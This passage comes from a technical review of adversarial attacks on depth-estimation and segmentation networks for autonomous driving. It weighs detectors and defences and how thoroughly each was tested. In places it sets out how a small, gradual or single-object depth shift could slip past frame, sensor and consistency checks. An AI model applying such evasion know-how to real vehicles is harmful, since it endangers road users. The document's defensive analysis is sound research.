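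The same reasoning weakens the claim by Klingner and colleagues that their detector "cannot be fooled even if the attacker has white box knowledge". Their informed attacker tried to cause as much error as possible while keeping the edges consistent, and they suggest that these goals conflict. They don't conflict for an attacker who only wants the street to look 10 per cent closer, because the desired depth map has the same normalised edges as the original. Adding the reward for matching edges also failed to lower the detection rate in their tests, so the attack may not have optimised edge consistency well. A stronger test would give the attacker a specific depth map to produce.

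That experiment would be fairly easy to run. Klingner and colleagues evaluated the detector on 200 KITTI images from the benchmark that Wong and colleagues used, at the same resolution, and published their code. One could compare the detector's alarm rate for a shift of the whole scene, a shift of all vehicles and the removal of one vehicle, all at the same strength. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such a comparison.

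### Deleted pedestrians in segmentation

*Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) compares local and image-wide attacks on segmentation networks, though with a different kind of detector. The detector uses the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes at each pixel. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is low if the network assigns 99 per cent to "road" and much higher if it assigns 50 per cent each to "road" and "person".

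The detector averages this entropy and two related measures over the image, and passes them to a simple classifier along with the average probability of each class. On Cityscapes, its accuracy reached 96.9 per cent on an attack that deleted people, even though only about 15 per cent of the pixels in the attacked predictions were wrong. It was less accurate on an iterative untargeted attack that caused errors across far more of the image. Under that attack, the network often predicted a few large regions with high confidence, so the output was badly wrong but did not look uncertain.

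Here, a localised attack was easier to detect than one that damaged the whole prediction, despite the averaging. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the person-deletion attack could change each pixel value by up to 10 per cent of the full range, or about 26 brightness levels, while the untargeted attacks were limited to 4, 8 and 16 levels. The 10 per cent limit is also five times the largest bound used by Wong and colleagues. The stronger perturbation may have raised the uncertainty well outside the areas where people were deleted. In the entropy maps, the background was more uncertain than the road and the cars.

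In their 2024 study, Maag and colleagues added attacks that relabel all cars or all pedestrians as road. For DeepLabv3+, a convolutional segmentation network, attacks that deleted a class were detected with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) between 80 and 100 per cent. The AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. They also gave a small neural network the full entropy map instead of the averages. The full map and the averages were both often among the best inputs for detection, so averaging lost less than the dilution argument would suggest.

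Part of the reason may be that uncertainty spreads further than the wrong labels do. An attack can leave the road labelled as road while lowering the network's confidence in that label. The same could happen in depth estimation, but Monodepth2 outputs a single distance for each pixel, with no probabilities from which to compute entropy. Testing this would require a depth network that also estimates its uncertainty, and an attacker who doesn't try to control that estimate. Both studies assumed that the detector was secret.

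### Scoring objects separately

An obvious way to address dilution is to give each object its own score. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) partly take this approach in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. They criticise the edge detector of Klingner and colleagues as probably weak against local perturbations, and instead compare the objects found by two networks, one that draws boxes around objects and one that outlines them.

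Two detections match if they overlap by enough (half their combined area, for example) and have the same label. The detector then calculates what share of the boxes have a match and what share of the outlines have one, and combines the two shares using the harmonic mean:

C = 2 · C_box · C_outline / (C_box + C_outline)

The detector flags a possible attack when C is low. Because the formula counts objects rather than pixels, a distant pedestrian affects C as much as a truck beside the camera does.

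Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 street images with an attack that changed pixels by up to 16 brightness levels. Every pair had an AUC above 85 per cent, most were above 95 per cent, and the best reached 99.9 per cent. Networks with similar designs often failed together but in different ways, for example by adding different numbers of nonexistent motorcycles, so their outputs still differed.

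The attack cut one network's accuracy score from 30.2 to 0.18, so it found almost nothing correctly. Removing a single object would be much harder to spot because the last step still averages over the image. If both networks find ten cars and the attack removes one from the boxes, C falls from 1 to 0.95. If there are only two cars, it falls to 0.67. Chen and colleagues mention that a threshold of 0.75 would already cause false alarms, so losing one car out of ten would go unnoticed at any practical setting. They also report detecting a physical patch that caused a traffic sign to be missed. However, the method doesn't use depth, so a car at the wrong distance would still match perfectly.

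A detector for depth could keep each object's score separate and flag the image if any object looked wrong. It would use the segmentation to find each car's outline, then check the predicted depths inside it. The back of a real car is nearly upright, so its depth changes little from bottom to top. In the earlier example of a car removed at 12 m, the depth inside the outline instead rises from 12 m at the bottom towards 79 m at the top, like the depth of the road behind the car.

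A 10 per cent shift is harder to detect. The program could look for a step in depth where the car meets the road, but depth maps are often blurred at edges, and the network may also shift the depth of the nearby road. A shift of the whole scene would produce no step.

Scoring each object separately also creates more chances for a false alarm. With ten objects and a 5 per cent false alarm rate for each, about 40 per cent of clean images would trigger at least one alarm if the errors were independent. Keeping the rate at 5 per cent per image requires a rate of about 0.5 per cent per object. Suppose the check compares each car's estimated distance with a reference distance, and its normal error has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, close to the usual error of Monodepth2. At the 0.5 per cent rate, it would detect a 10 per cent shift of one car only about 6 per cent of the time, but it would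 easily detect a shift from 20 m to 80 m.

Scoring objects separately solves the dilution problem for removals and large shifts, but it helps little with shifts no larger than the network's normal errors.

### Checks across video frames

A driving system receives a series of images, and the predicted distance to a car shouldn't change abruptly between them. The usual test uses optical flow, an estimate of how each point moves across the image, to find the same point in two frames and compare its depths. *Video Depth Anything* (2025) criticises this test for assuming that a point's depth stays the same from one frame to the next.

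Distances on a road usually change between frames even without an attack, so a check that compares depth between frames has to allow for the car's own movement first. At 15 m/s and ten frames per second, a car approaching a parked vehicle gets 1.5 m closer in each frame. If the distance falls from 20 m to 18.5 m, that is a change of 7.5 per cent.

Suppose an attacker then makes the vehicle look 10 per cent farther away in the second frame only:

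| Frame | True distance | Attack on the second frame only | Attack on every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 m | 20.0 m | 22.0 m |
| 2 | 18.5 m | 20.35 m | 20.35 m |
| 3 | 17.0 m | 17.0 m | 18.7 m |

The attack on one frame makes the vehicle seem to back away slightly and then jump more than 3 m closer. The attack on every frame makes it seem to approach smoothly at 16.5 m/s instead of 15 m/s. When software checks this motion against the speedometer, a local attack is harder to detect, because the false motion of a single vehicle looks just like a vehicle rolling towards the camera at 1.5 m/s. An attack that shifts the whole street gives every parked car and building the same discrepancy, and the software could average over all of them.

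The false depths in successive frames would have to agree closely enough to look like smooth motion. An attacker who managed this could also avoid a jump at the start by introducing the error gradually, at half a per cent per frame over two seconds.

Normal flicker limits how sensitive the check can be. *STATIC* (2024), which presents a depth network for video, reports frame-to-frame inconsistency scores of 0.099 for Depth Anything V2 and 0.111 for a version of Manydepth. If these are average relative differences, as is common for such measures, ordinary predictions already vary by about 10 per cent. That variation would hide a small attack but not the sudden removal of a car.

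The detector in *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) checks for disagreement between cameras with overlapping views and between successive frames. It reduces the current and previous images from three cameras in the CARLA simulator to 64 numbers each, then compares them using attention layers. It is trained to recognise three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and perturbations that fill the scene with ghost objects.

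Sahu and colleagues report better detection than existing methods. In their driving tests, the attacks cut driving scores by up to 99 per cent, and attacking only some of the frames was enough to cause severe failures. The unattacked frames in between should help a detector that compares frames. But all three attacks disturb the image broadly, whereas shifting a single vehicle by 2 m might barely affect the 64 numbers that summarise an entire image. The detector also examines the images instead of the depth maps, so it would have to detect the perturbation itself.

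### Checks against other sensors

A laser scanner measures distance directly, so it provides the correct value that the image alone lacks. If the depth map places a car at 80 m and the scanner measures 20 m, a simple comparison is enough to detect the error. An attack that removes a car from the depth map creates a similar conflict if some laser points fall on the car. Radar can also provide this check for large metal objects, though it measures direction less precisely.

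When depth estimates are checked against a laser scanner, a small local shift is harder to detect than an equal shift of the whole scene. A 10 per cent disagreement on one car is within Monodepth2's usual error. If an attack shifts the whole scene by 10 per cent, thousands of points disagree in the same direction, and averaging them removes much of the noise, although errors in the overall scale and changes in camera tilt remain. The opposite is true when the check uses normalised depth edges.

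A second camera gives a similar check without a laser. Software can use the predicted depth to rebuild one camera's image from the other's, as Monodepth2 does in training. With the cameras arranged as described at the beginning, a car at 20 m has a disparity of 18.9 pixels and a car at 22 m has 17.2, so a 10 per cent shift misplaces the car by 1.7 pixels in the full-size image. Removing a car at 12 m by giving it the road's depth misplaces parts of the car by more than 20 pixels.

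An attacker can also target both cameras, as in the stereo attacks described earlier. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) notes that some stereo attacks used patterns that could not look the same to both cameras in the real world, and a rebuilt image would easily expose such patterns.

Laser scanners can also be attacked. *ATLAS* (2026) is a benchmark of attacks that add false laser points or delete real ones in recorded driving sequences, and it tests networks that use several frames or combine laser and camera data. *AdvMTO* (2026) designs an object to hide from cameras and laser scanners together, taking earlier frames into account. Its review of previous work lists attacks on combinations of camera, laser and radar, as well as camera patches that mislead systems with a working laser scanner. The survey *SoK* (2026) treats attacks on combined sensors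 as an emerging threat.

These attacks mostly target systems that merge the sensors' data to find objects. A separate check that compares the sensors' distances before merging could still detect a patch that fools only the camera. To defeat this check, the attacker has to make both sensors give the same false distance, which is harder than fooling the camera alone. But someone who can alter the camera's data inside the car may also be able to alter the laser data.

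*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concerns attacks that disturb the synchronisation between sensors. If a car is travelling at 15 m/s and its laser data arrives a tenth of a second late, the measured distance to a parked car is wrong by 1.5 m. A check strict enough to catch a 2 m shift would tolerate little more delay than this, and an attacker could cause repeated false alarms until the system ignored them.

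The accuracy of a geometric check can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (Kawachi and Matsuura, 2026) studied a system outside driving that recognises places from a colour image and a depth map. The attacker submits a depth map generated by a monocular network instead of a real sensor reading, and the detector compares its geometry with an earlier recording of the place. The detector's AUC was at least 99.7 per cent when the attacker had only an estimate of the camera's focal length and other internal settings, but fell to between 54 and 61 per cent, close to guessing, when the attacker had the exact settings. A retrained detector could still use small errors in how the two recordings lined up.

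## Defences and what they have been tested against

A detector flags an attack but does not correct the false depth map. Other defences try to keep the predicted depth accurate during an attack, either by changing the image before it reaches the network or by changing the network itself.

The result of a test depends heavily on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker computes the perturbation with the defence in place, so the perturbation is optimised against the defence as well as the network. A much easier test applies a perturbation made for the unprotected network to the protected one. Perturbations mostly fail on networks they were not made for, so almost any retraining would look like a defence in the easier test.

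### Blurring and retraining against whole-scene shifts

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. It largely cancels a perturbation that adds 0.02 to one pixel and subtracts 0.02 from the next, but it preserves most of a perturbation that adds 0.02 across a whole area.

Wong and colleagues blurred images after adding perturbations that rescaled the whole scene. In a separate test of adversarial training, they computed such perturbations for KITTI training images and retrained Monodepth2 to predict the same depths with and without them. The table gives the approximate error relative to a target 10 per cent nearer or farther, and the share of the shift that the attack still achieved.

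| Defence | Error at ξ = 0.002 | Share of shift | Error at ξ = 0.02 | Share of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 67–73% | under 0.5% | about 95% |
| Gaussian blur | about 7% | 23–37% | 3% | 67–73% |
| Adversarial training | 7% | 23–37% | 5% | 45–55% |

Blurring weakened the attack but did not stop it. With the perturbation bound raised tenfold, the attack did as well on blurred images as it had on unblurred ones with the smallest bound. Adversarial training worked better than blurring at the largest bound, but the attack still moved the predicted scene about half the intended distance.

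The attacker in the blurring test did not adapt, since the blur was applied after the perturbation was finished. Blurring is an averaging operation with an exact gradient, so an adaptive attacker could include it in every step of the attack and would probably find smoother patterns that survive it. The paper's supplement doesn't make clear whether Wong and colleagues tested the retrained network with new perturbations or reused old ones. If they reused old ones, a new attack would probably be more effective.

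The supplement also doesn't report the retrained network's accuracy on clean images. This matters because the training formula only compares the network's two predictions and has no term for correct depth. If both predictions come from the network being trained, it could satisfy the formula perfectly by predicting 10 m for every pixel of every image.

Neither test provides much evidence about class-specific attacks. Every perturbation rescaled the depth of the whole street, and the network was retrained only on perturbations of that kind. An attack on vehicles alone has a different target, concentrates its changes around the vehicles and must leave the road's predicted depth unchanged. Blurring might remove the fine detail that separates a car's depth from the road's, but it also softens the outlines of pedestrians and signs, which could make their depth easier to change.

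Nobody appears to have measured how blurring affects attacks on individual classes, and there is no particular reason to expect it to affect them all equally. If it added 2.5 percentage points to the error for every class, roughly what it added for whole scenes at the largest bound, the attack on vehicles would still achieve about two-thirds of a 10 per cent shift, while the attack on people would achieve less than a quarter.

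### Hiding the least useful pixels

Hu and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks*, used the sparse masks described earlier as a defence by giving the depth network only the masked image. They conjectured that attacks work mainly through the pixels that matter least, so hiding those pixels should remove most of the perturbation.

The test used 654 indoor images. A single-step attack with a bound of 0.1 raised the depth network's root mean square error from 0.555 to 1.139. Masking the attacked images with masks computed from the clean originals reduced the error to 0.712, compared with 0.683 for masked images without an attack. This supports the conjecture, but a real system has no clean original. With masks computed from the attacked images, the error was 0.943, because the perturbation also caused errors in the network that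 predicts the masks.

Hu and Okatani therefore trained the mask network on attacked images and left the depth network unchanged. The next table shows errors for this version and for a depth network that they adversarially trained without a mask. The attack took ten steps with a bound of 0.1.

| | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.555 | 1.792 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.682 | 0.677 |
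| Original network with the trained mask | 0.615 | 0.655 |

The mask reduces clean accuracy by about 11 per cent, half as much as adversarial training does in the same experiment. But all the perturbations were computed only for the original network, not the one in the middle row, which may explain why that network's error is slightly lower under attack than without one.

An attacker who knew about the mask did far better. When Hu and Okatani computed a single-step attack through both the depth network and a mask network trained on clean images, the error reached 1.108, almost as high as with no defence. They report no such attack on the improved mask network and state that their defence assumes the attacker doesn't know about it.

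The attack also aimed to increase the error over the whole depth map, not to move one object. The mask might help against an object-specific attack if the perturbation lay in surroundings that the mask hides. But the masks often keep the outline and interior of small objects, where much of a removal perturbation lies. In street scenes they also keep the area around the vanishing point, so some of the surroundings remain open to attack.

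The mask network gives attackers another way to exploit context. Because it uses the entire image, an attacker might change a pedestrian's surroundings so that the mask network hides the pedestrian's pixels. The depth network would then receive an image with the pedestrian already missing. Training the depth network to rely less on context, as Saha and colleagues did for an object detector, would not prevent this attack unless the mask network received the same training.

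### Training on altered cars

The most developed defence for driving comes from Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*. It adapts the self-supervised training of Monodepth2:

1. Paste a picture of a car into two neighbouring views of a street, with the size and position that a flat board at a chosen distance would have.
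2. Alter the car in one view so that the network places it too far away.
3. Predict the depth from the altered view.
4. Use that depth and the second view to rebuild the first view as it was before the alteration.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the difference between the rebuilt view and the unaltered one.

With the stereo cameras used in earlier examples, a car at 8 m has a disparity of about 47 pixels. If the altered car makes the network predict 12 m, the program looks for the car's colours only 32 pixels away and rebuilds it wrongly. The network can reduce the mismatch only by predicting the right depth despite the pattern.

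The alterations resemble patches more than faint noise because they can change up to a tenth of the car's pixels by any amount. The car appears at random distances of 5 to 10 m and at angles of up to 30 degrees. Fine-tuning an existing network this way took about 10 hours.

The table gives the results in metres. Its first row is the average error against measured distances in KITTI. The other rows show how much an attack on the car changed the predicted depth, averaged over distances of 5 to 30 m.

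| | Monodepth2, original | Monodepth2, hardened | DepthHints, original | DepthHints, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 2.13 | 2.16 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| A tenth of the pixels, any amount | 6.08 | 0.25 | 3.19 | 0.27 |
| Every pixel, up to 0.05 | 4.74 | 0.82 | 3.11 | 0.62 |
| Every pixel, up to 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 6.44 | 1.27 |
| Every pixel, up to 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 18.37 | 3.09 |
| Patch on a tenth of the car | 2.71 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

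The loss of accuracy on clean images is small. Monodepth2's average relative error fell slightly, from 0.106 to 0.105, but its root mean square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, rose by 4 per cent. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, a 2024 follow-up by Cheng, Han and colleagues, repeats a comparison with training the network from scratch. Training from scratch gave more protection against strong attacks, but raised the average error on clean images to 2.47 m, 16 per cent above the original.

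An average over whole images can hide a larger loss on particular objects. If cars supplied 2 per cent of the measured points, an extra error of 1.75 m on every car would raise the overall average by only 0.035 m, which is the increase for Monodepth2. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) gives some reason for concern because it reports that the hardened network made "considerable errors" even on unattacked samples, although the patches affected it less than the original network. The paper shows these errors only in pictures, so their size is unclear.

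### How hard the attacks tried

In these digital tests, the attacker could compute new perturbations for each hardened network. This is a much better test than Hu and Okatani used for their improved mask. However, the attacker computed the bounded perturbations in 10 steps, whereas Wong and colleagues used 500, and there are signs that stronger attacks exist.

A pattern computed on a differently trained version of Monodepth2 changed the hardened network's prediction by 0.29 m, compared with 0.25 m for a pattern computed with the network's own gradients. An attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one using a pattern computed on another network. The difference is only 4 cm and may be chance, but it suggests that 0.25 m is not the largest change an attacker could cause.

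Cheng and colleagues also tried APGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size and that researchers normally use as a stricter test. At a bound of 0.1, it changed the hardened network's prediction by only 0.93 m, less than the 1.53 m of the ordinary iterative attack, so its settings may have suited this task poorly. A gradient-free search with 5,000 queries changed the prediction by 0.42 m, which gives no sign that the defence merely hides useful gradients from the attacker.

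For the physical test, the researchers drove behind a real car carrying the patch from their 2022 attack. The original network's depth map had a hole where the car should have been, but the hardened network's map had none. Both networks received the same recording, and the patch appears to have been designed for the original network. A fair adaptive test would require printing a new patch optimised against the hardened network.

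### Objects the network had not practised on

All the attacks push an object farther away, so they resemble an instance-specific attack more than the tests of blurring and masking do. But the published loss has no mask and doesn't penalise changes to the rest of the depth map. The results also don't cover bringing a car 10 per cent closer, or removing a car by giving it the depth of the road behind it.

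The 0.25 m figure is for the same black BMW that the network saw in training. Cheng and colleagues also attacked three other cars and a traffic barrier, each time allowing changes to a tenth of the pixels:

| Object | Original Monodepth2 | Hardened Monodepth2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black BMW, used in training | 6.08 m | 0.25 m | 96% |
| Blue Toyota | 4.26 m | 0.65 m | 85% |
| Grey Volvo | 6.38 m | 1.57 m | 75% |
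| White Subaru | 4.26 m | 1.41 m | 67% |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 m | 1.62 m | 64% |

The protection carries over to new objects, but the attack's remaining effect on the Subaru, the Volvo and the barrier is about six times that on the BMW. Part of what the network learned therefore seems to be specific to the BMW. Of the defence tests, this one comes closest to an evaluation by class, but it covers only one example of each object. It includes no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic signs, whose estimated depth behaved differently from that of cars in the digital attacks.

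Defences are also largely untested against changes to an object's surroundings. The main training method alters only pixels on the pasted car, so there is little reason to expect the network to resist patterns on the road in front of it. Cheng and colleagues trained one version without pasted objects, placing the alterations anywhere in the street image. When they attacked a car, this version had an error of 0.82 m, compared with 0.25 m for the main method. It might do better against a road marking, but they tested it only with attacks on objects.

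The method worked on other networks and scenes. On Manydepth, changing a tenth of the pixels had an effect of 2.68 m without the method and 0.30 m with it. Indoors, where the attack changed a square in the middle of the image, the method reduced the effect on Monodepth2 from 3.87 to 0.16 m.

### Guarantees against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch below a certain size can change the output by more than a stated amount. The proof applies to every possible pattern, so it also covers adaptive attackers. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024), which attacks depth and segmentation networks with patches that look like manhole covers, calls for defences of this kind.

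Such a guarantee is hard to make useful for depth estimation. Suppose a program predicts the depth five times, hiding a different part of the image each time, and takes the median at each pixel. If a patch can influence at most two of the predictions, the median stays between the lowest and highest of the other three. But when the patch is on a car, hiding the patch also hides part of the car. Those three predictions may then range from the car's true distance to that of the road behind it, so the median could miss the car without violating the guarantee. As of October 2026, no certified defence for monocular depth estimation in driving appears to have been published.

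### Defences on newer networks

Most of these results concern networks from 2019 or earlier. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) describes a shift to depth models built on large general-purpose image models such as DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion. The few robustness tests on these newer depth models mostly address different problems.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) presents a defence that requires no retraining. It combines several sets of DINOv2 features for an image before a final layer predicts the depth. The depth test used 648 indoor images and a ten-step attack meant to increase the error over the whole depth map, with a bound of 8 brightness levels out of 255 (about 0.031). The paper's description of this attack doesn't mention computing gradients through the step that combines the features,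 as an adaptive attacker would.

*OpenDepth* (2026) trains a newer model to withstand ordinary image corruption rather than attacks, but its results are relevant to the choice of training target. For night scenes, where the model's predictions for clean images were unreliable, training it to match the true depth worked better than training it to match those predictions. Wong and colleagues trained Monodepth2 to match its own predictions, so their method could preserve existing mistakes. Cheng and colleagues also found that true depths gave better protection than predicted ones in supervised adversarial training (0.75 m against 0.94 m), but rebuilding the second view worked better than either.

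*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, which covers camera damage, has the clearest test of an adaptive attacker on a recent driving network. In daytime scenes, two methods of cleaning up the image left 30 to 45 per cent of the depth shift in place. One enhancement method changed predicted depths by 7.8 per cent even without an attack, and another strengthened a night-time attack that made things look closer, from 32.4 to 37.8 per cent.

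The paper also describes fine-tuning md4all, a depth network, on images with random simulated scratches. For each version of the network, it reports the error without an attack separately from the shift added by a new attack optimised against that version. A scratch stays in one place in the image and can't follow a class of object, so the results don't carry over to class-specific attacks. The same procedure would work for those attacks, with a masked target for each class and separate measurements of the depth inside and outside the mask.
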